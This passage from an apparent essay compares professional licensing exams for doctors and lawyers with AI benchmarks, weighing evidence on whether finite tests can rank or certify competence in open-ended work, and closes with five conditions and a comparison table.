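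In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. None met the employee standard. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, because that index counts individual successes, whereas Epoch's standard is whether Epoch could hand over a whole type of task. Epoch has already handed over basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step.

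The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of what doctors and lawyers do, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI could do those tasks. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, because it is hard to standardise. The models in the Oxford trial did badly under those conditions.

### Licensing AI in stages

If exam scores are weak evidence about practice, regulators could also require AI to complete a period of supervised work, as they do with new doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), an article by Bressman, Shachar and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, proposes licensing clinical AI similarly to doctors. Regulators now mostly treat medical software as a device with a specific purpose, which suits a program that reads one type of scan better than a system that can discuss any illness.

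Utah has tried something similar on a small scale. In a pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot excludes some riskier types of drugs, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system handles that class by itself. The American Medical Association warned that using AI without doctors' involvement could put patients at risk.

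A review of 250 cases can catch a common fault but not a rare one. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 renewals without any. No trainee doctor could build such a record before getting a licence. An AI system could do so within months if enough patients used it, but someone would have to pay doctors to check its work.

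Supervision also depends on how carefully the supervisors check. In *Lacey*, the lawyers who filed the brief were supposed to check the AI's work. A supervisor who has seen hundreds of correct renewals in a row may stop reading them carefully and miss errors, which would make a clean record weaker evidence that the AI performs well.

Another objection is that an AI system can change overnight. A doctor who completes residency is still the same person a year later, but a company may replace the model behind its product several times in that year. A new version could do better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Regulators would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new period of supervision. If every update required one, companies would have a reason to keep patients on an older, worse model.

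An AI model's mistakes can also affect more patients than a doctor's. When one doctor misunderstands a drug interaction, that doctor's patients are at risk, and colleagues may notice. If thousands of clinics use the same model, it can repeat the error in all of them. But the company can correct every copy at once. It can also keep a complete record of the model's decisions for regulators to compare with patient outcomes, which is better data than researchers studying doctors' exam scores have usually had.

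## Does the licensing record support or undercut the unmeasurability argument?

People who think a finite test can measure a general AI system can turn the record of licensing into a short argument.

1. Medical practice is open-ended, and no list of its tasks is complete.
2. If open-endedness made competence unmeasurable by finite tests, doctors' scores on a finite exam would not predict how their patients fare.
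3. The scores do predict it, modestly.
4. So open-endedness alone does not make competence unmeasurable.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is also narrow, since it leaves open whether any particular AI benchmark works.

The first premise is true, but doctors' work is open-ended in two ways: they meet endless variations on known illnesses and, occasionally, an illness nobody has described. Abulela and colleagues studied only common conditions, so their result is evidence that scores predict how well doctors treat new patients with familiar diseases. The main studies of doctors' scores don't compare how high and low scorers handled a disease that was new to medicine, as Covid-19 was in early 2020.

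The second premise is weaker than it looks, because scores might predict outcomes by reflecting diligence or by helping doctors get better residency places. The exam would then predict patient care without measuring medical competence. This matters for AI because a model can score well without being diligent or getting a better residency place. It is safer to conclude that a finite exam can carry information about open-ended work.

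For the third premise, the evidence from medicine is fairly good, although The Sheriff of Sodium disputes the main study of the licensing exam. In *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) list many more positive results, though two of the three work for organisations that run medical exams. In Quebec, for instance, doctors' exam scores were still related to the quality of their care four to seven years later. Another study found 19 percent lower mortality among heart attack patients whose internist or cardiologist was board-certified.

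Margolis and colleagues think the ideal evidence would compare people who pass with people who fail. Licensing boards can't make that comparison because people who fail never practise. Doctors can practise without certification, so those with and without it can be compared. However, an uncertified doctor may never have taken the exam, or may have trained differently, so the 19 percent can't be attributed to knowledge alone.

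The argument would be much shakier if it relied on the bar exam, given the weak and disputed results from Nevada.

Measurement experts also disagree about whether to judge a licensing exam by how test takers later perform on the job. The National Research Council's *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) describes this dispute over teacher licensing tests. Richard Jaeger thought evidence of later performance did not fit the tests' purpose and was virtually impossible to obtain in a trustworthy form. Other researchers replied that a test should have some demonstrable power to identify minimally competent teachers. The council's committee wanted evidence beyond expert reviews of the questions but did not insist on studies of classroom performance.

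The third premise of the licensing reply is about prediction, so anyone who sides with Jaeger has to give up that reply. The same goes for bar examiners who hold, as The Bar Examiner did, that their exam does not try to predict how lawyers will perform.

### Are the correlations too weak?

A defender of the unmeasurability argument can answer that such weak correlations don't count as measurement. In the Pennsylvania data, doctors' scores correlated at about 0.13 with their effects on patient deaths. If we pick two doctors at random, the higher scorer will have the better effect on deaths only about 54 percent of the time.

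One reply is that the outcome measures are noisy. *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care* found that differences between doctors accounted for only 6.4 percent of the variation in patients' ratings of how well their doctor communicated. Nearly 92 percent came from differences between patients of the same doctor and from other error. Even a perfect test of communication skill could therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.25 (√0.064) with a single patient's rating. Averaging many patients' ratings for each doctor raises that maximum.

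This reply does less to explain the figure of 0.13, because the Pennsylvania model already separates each doctor's effect from chance differences between patients. The remaining errors, such as crediting a patient's outcome to the wrong doctor, could make the relationship look weaker than it is, but nobody knows whether they do.

Another reply is that other predictors may do no better than exams. According to ABIM, supervisors' ratings of new American hospitalists did not predict deaths or readmissions among their patients. But *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that ratings of residents' professionalism and communication were associated with what patients later reported about those doctors.

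Law may have better predictors too. Shultz and Zedeck, who identified the 26 lawyering skills used in the Nevada study, also built a new set of tests. The California Bar Journal reports that scores on these tests correlated significantly with ratings on 24 of the skills, compared with eight for traditional academic indicators. However, in a sample of 1,148 people, the number of alumni in their study, even a correlation of 0.06 would be significant. The result also gives little support to a critic of finite tests, because the new tests are finite as well.

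The objection therefore becomes that finite tests measure open-ended competence poorly, rather than that they can't measure it. How much that matters depends on the decision. A correlation of 0.13 might justify excluding the weakest candidates nationwide, where small improvements add up, but it is almost useless to a patient choosing between two doctors.

### Ranking people and establishing a level

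In this dispute, "measure" can mean either ranking people or establishing their level. A test ranks people if those with higher scores tend to do better work. It establishes their level if a score shows how well someone will do the work, and so whether they are good enough. Similarly, we could use an unmarked thermometer to find out which of two rooms was warmer, but not whether either was warm enough for a baby.

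Exam makers design licensing exams to establish whether candidates have reached a required level of competence. *Testing in certification licensure settings*, a guide for the testing industry, contrasts them with employment tests, which typically rank applicants for a job. But almost all the evidence from practice is about ranking, because researchers mostly compare high and low scorers among people who passed. Even doctors with very high scores often missed recommended diabetes checks, so a high rank doesn't guarantee good work.

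Outcome data can show what level of performance an exam score represents, not just how it ranks against other scores. The Pennsylvania data, for example, link each score to an expected patient death rate, but only for doctors like those in the study. Nobody can use these data to predict the death rate among patients treated by an AI system with the same score.

The reply based on licensing exams requires only that a finite exam can rank people. If higher scorers do even slightly better in open-ended work, the exam must carry some information about that work. The unmeasurability argument starts from what researchers, buyers and regulators want to know, which isn't the same for all of them. A buyer choosing between two AI products can use a ranking, but a regulator deciding whether to allow either of them needs to know its absolute level of competence. The licensing record is good evidence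 that finite tests can rank people in open-ended work, but hardly any evidence that they can establish a level of competence for AI.

Kane makes the more modest claim that failing a licensing exam is evidence that a candidate's competence is too low. This could also hold for AI, if a machine also needs what the exam tests to do the job.

### Abilities that go together in people

Examiners can test a few abilities and infer others because human abilities tend to be correlated. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on a varied set of cognitive tests. People share a biology, and doctors share much of their schooling, so someone who can diagnose a patient on paper can usually also follow a conversation.

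These links need not hold for AI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* gives the example of vocabulary, which is related to general intelligence in children. A language model's designers determine its vocabulary, so vocabulary size would be an absurd measure of the model's intelligence.

Researchers have also found strong correlations between abilities in AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation. Krakauer's figure was 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. If these figures are taken at face value, abilities are more closely correlated in AI models than in people.

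Krakauer gives several reasons not to take these figures at face value. Companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on overlapping text and optimise them for known benchmarks. Later models are therefore better than early ones at everything. This produces high correlations even if, among models released at the same time, skill in mathematics is a poor guide to skill in programming. Kearns raises a similar concern about model size.

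Krakauer also found that the general factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. AI abilities may be becoming less correlated, but Krakauer treats the change as provisional. The later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

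Kearns offers more encouraging evidence. He built a statistical model that separates an AI model's size from its abilities and fitted it to public leaderboard results. The statistical model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than an existing method based on the relationship between size and performance. Estimated abilities can therefore help predict how AI models do on new tasks, at least when those tasks are also benchmark questions.

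Part of the objection still holds. A factor calculated from benchmark scores describes only the abilities the benchmarks test. It doesn't show how those abilities relate to the ones examiners take for granted in people, which matters most. No analysis of exam scores alone can show whether a model will deliver a finished project.

The human pattern is also much better established. Psychologists first described it in 1904 and have since found it across many populations and sets of tests, so examiners can rely on it without agreeing on its cause. In AI, a new training method could change the pattern within months.

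### The rest of the licensing system

The doctors in the outcome studies had all completed medical school and residency, so a defender of the unmeasurability argument can credit their training for good results. Training may well explain the overall level of care, but it doesn't explain why exam scores still predicted differences in results among doctors who had all finished residency and worked in the same hospitals.

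The objection also creates a problem for defenders of the unmeasurability argument, because residency is a finite sample too. Supervisors watch a trainee treat a limited number of patients and infer how the trainee will treat others. If no finite sample could support a conclusion about open-ended work, supervised practice would be no better than an exam.

A defender of the unmeasurability argument can reply that a resident's patients come from the real world, while exam questions come from people who had to imagine them. This is a good reply, but it replaces the objection that tests are finite with an objection about who chooses the cases.

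Real cases can also be a poor sample of professional practice. Kane notes that interns work in only a few settings and that supervisors are unlikely to give them high-risk work. Real work is hard to judge consistently, too. Kane writes that the National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside assessment of medical students, but when two observers rated the same student with different patients, they agreed no more often than they would by chance.

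Exams and supervised practice have different weaknesses, and each partly makes up for the other's. If an AI system has only taken the exam, the evidence from supervised practice is missing.

### One profession or general capability

Licensing boards claim only that a person has minimum competence in one profession, which is far less than general capability. But one profession is enough to show that open-endedness does not by itself prevent measurement, because medicine is open-ended and competence in it can still be measured.

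But a further problem is that nobody has described general capability. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions the "stability" assumption, that a fixed set of tasks can reliably represent intelligence or capability. The assumption is reasonable for a profession over a few years, because laws limit what its members do and surveys record it. It is much less reasonable for a general AI system, because users keep finding new uses for it.

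Government licensing supports the defender on this point. Margolis and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that more than 1,100 professions require a licence, and no state offers a single exam that covers them all. They also worry about certificates that imply broader competence than the exam tested. If a cancer specialist takes an assessment focused on breast cancer but is certified in general oncology, patients may not realise how narrow the assessment was. Raji and colleagues make much the same complaint about benchmarks described as testing "general" understanding.

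Licensing is therefore a precedent for many separate tests, each with a stated scope, but not for a single score covering everything an AI system can do. A system could take such tests in law, accounting and nursing, and its record would grow without ever being complete. That incompleteness would not matter to a law firm, which needs only the results for legal work.

### What remains of the four steps

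The unmeasurability argument begins with the claim that people want to know how a general AI system performs over an open-ended range of tasks. Evidence about exams could not refute this claim, which is about what people want. The next step is that every test set is finite. This is true but poses little problem for measurement, because a random sample's error hardly depends on the size of the domain.

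One of the two claims in the third step is that no complete list of tasks exists from which to sample fairly. Doctors and lawyers have no such list either, so its absence alone can't prevent measurement. Raji and colleagues also complain that benchmark makers choose tasks for convenience. The professions at least partly remedy this problem by using a practice analysis to guide the choice.

The other claim is that nothing assures us that success on tested tasks will carry over to untested ones. Outcome studies provide modest assurance for doctors, but the evidence for AI is thin and mixed, so the claim still stands there. This is a gap in current knowledge that further research could fill, not a permanent limit on finite tests.

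The licensing record most weakens the inference from these steps to the conclusion. The second step and the first half of the third are true of medicine, yet finite exams still provide information about medical competence. A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that nobody has shown that any test set establishes how well a general AI system will do the work people give it.

The word "fixed" in the original conclusion also matters, because licensing exams aren't fixed. Examiners write new questions for each sitting and revise the outline as the profession changes, so the exams' record can't be used to defend a public test set that has stayed the same for years.

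### Why both sides can use a high score

People disagree about whether the rise in AI exam scores proves that finite tests track growing ability or that a system can pass a test without the competence the test stands for. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* takes the second view and calls it a logical fallacy to infer general intelligence from a correct answer.

This is correct about strict proof, but evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. How strongly a pass supports competence depends on how often incompetent systems would also pass. Suppose half of the available AI systems can do a certain job, and 95 percent of those pass the exam for it. If only 10 percent of the incompetent systems pass, a system that passes has about a 90 percent chance of being competent. If 90 percent of them pass, the chance is about 51 percent, barely higher than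 the 50 percent chance before the exam.

Critics and supporters see the same scores but make different assumptions about how often an incompetent system would pass. Examiners work hard to ensure that few incompetent people do. Margolis and colleagues point out that a licensing exam's results would be meaningless if a layperson could pass by looking up the answers with no time limit. Critics think a model that has absorbed the textbooks is in a similar position. Supporters can answer that applying the law to new facts takes more than looking things up, and the best models now do this quite well in written exams.

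Exam scores can't settle this, so both sides need separate evidence of competence. The number of freelance projects that models completed rose sharply between late 2025 and late 2026. This helps the supporters, because the models that followed years of rising exam scores also did more real work. But any two things that improve over time will correlate, which is the problem Krakauer describes with benchmarks. The critics have the better case about the level of competence, since models that could already pass professional exams in 2025 completed hardly any of the projects.

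Either side can also make its view impossible to refute. A critic might treat every high score as a sign that the test was too easy and every low score as a sign that the model is incapable. A supporter might blame every failure in practice on bad instructions or careless users. *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, which sides with the critics, concedes that claims of generality are hard to disprove conclusively. Both sides could avoid this by stating in advance which results from real work would change their minds.

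### When a finite test is informative

The objections and replies suggest five conditions under which a finite test informs us about an open-ended domain.

Nobody can check whether a test's questions represent the work unless someone has described that work. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what the benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

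Extra questions reduce chance error, but they don't make up for work that the test leaves out. Alaa and colleagues found that, compared with real hospital notes, MedQA has too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment. Question writers could check their coverage against medicine's detailed public catalogues of diseases, drugs and procedures. In Bean and colleagues' review, fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

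To infer untested abilities from tested ones, we need to know how the two are related in the people or systems taking the test, and how those test-takers prepared. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, recommends that benchmarks control for how much experience a system gained in training. Without that control, a developer can raise a system's score by training it on more data.

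Comparing scores with real work shows how well test-takers can do that work, as well as how they rank, and it can reveal that one of the other conditions has failed. Chollet asks benchmark makers to establish statistically how success on the test relates to success on real-world tasks. Raji and colleagues cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms in standard datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2 percent of the benchmark papers they reviewed compared their results with a more realistic setting.

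Exams need new questions because old ones leak, and because the work and the test takers change. According to Margolis and colleagues, medical boards that test certified doctors on a few questions at a time write and try out new questions every year, because they show doctors the answers immediately. Software can generate thousands of questions from templates in seconds, but there is little or no evidence that questions from one template differ enough to keep someone who has seen one from having an advantage on the next. Updating an AI benchmark by rewording old questions has the same problem.

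The table shows how the licensing exams for doctors and lawyers and the benchmarks for general-purpose AI systems rate against these conditions. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Condition | Doctors | Lawyers | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described domain | Met | Met | Unmet: no agreed account of general capability |
| Broad sampling | Partly met: no separate clinical skills exam | Partly met: no live work with clients | Partly met: many subjects, few complete real tasks |
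| Known population | Met | Met | Unmet: models and training methods change quickly |
| Checks against outcomes | Partly met: modest links among those who passed | Partly met: weak and disputed links | Partly met: some trials and tests on paid work |
| Renewal | Partly met: new questions, but no routine retest for a licence | Partly met: new questions, but no routine retest for a licence | Partly met: new benchmarks, but no routine retest after updates |

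A narrower product would do better in the AI column. A system that only renews prescriptions for certain drugs has a well-described domain, and its maker could keep the same model in use long enough for researchers to study it.

When checking scores against outcomes, AI researchers can also compare results on both sides of a pass mark. Licensing boards can't, because they would have to let people who failed treat patients. Researchers can give low-scoring and high-scoring models the same past cases without putting any patient at risk.
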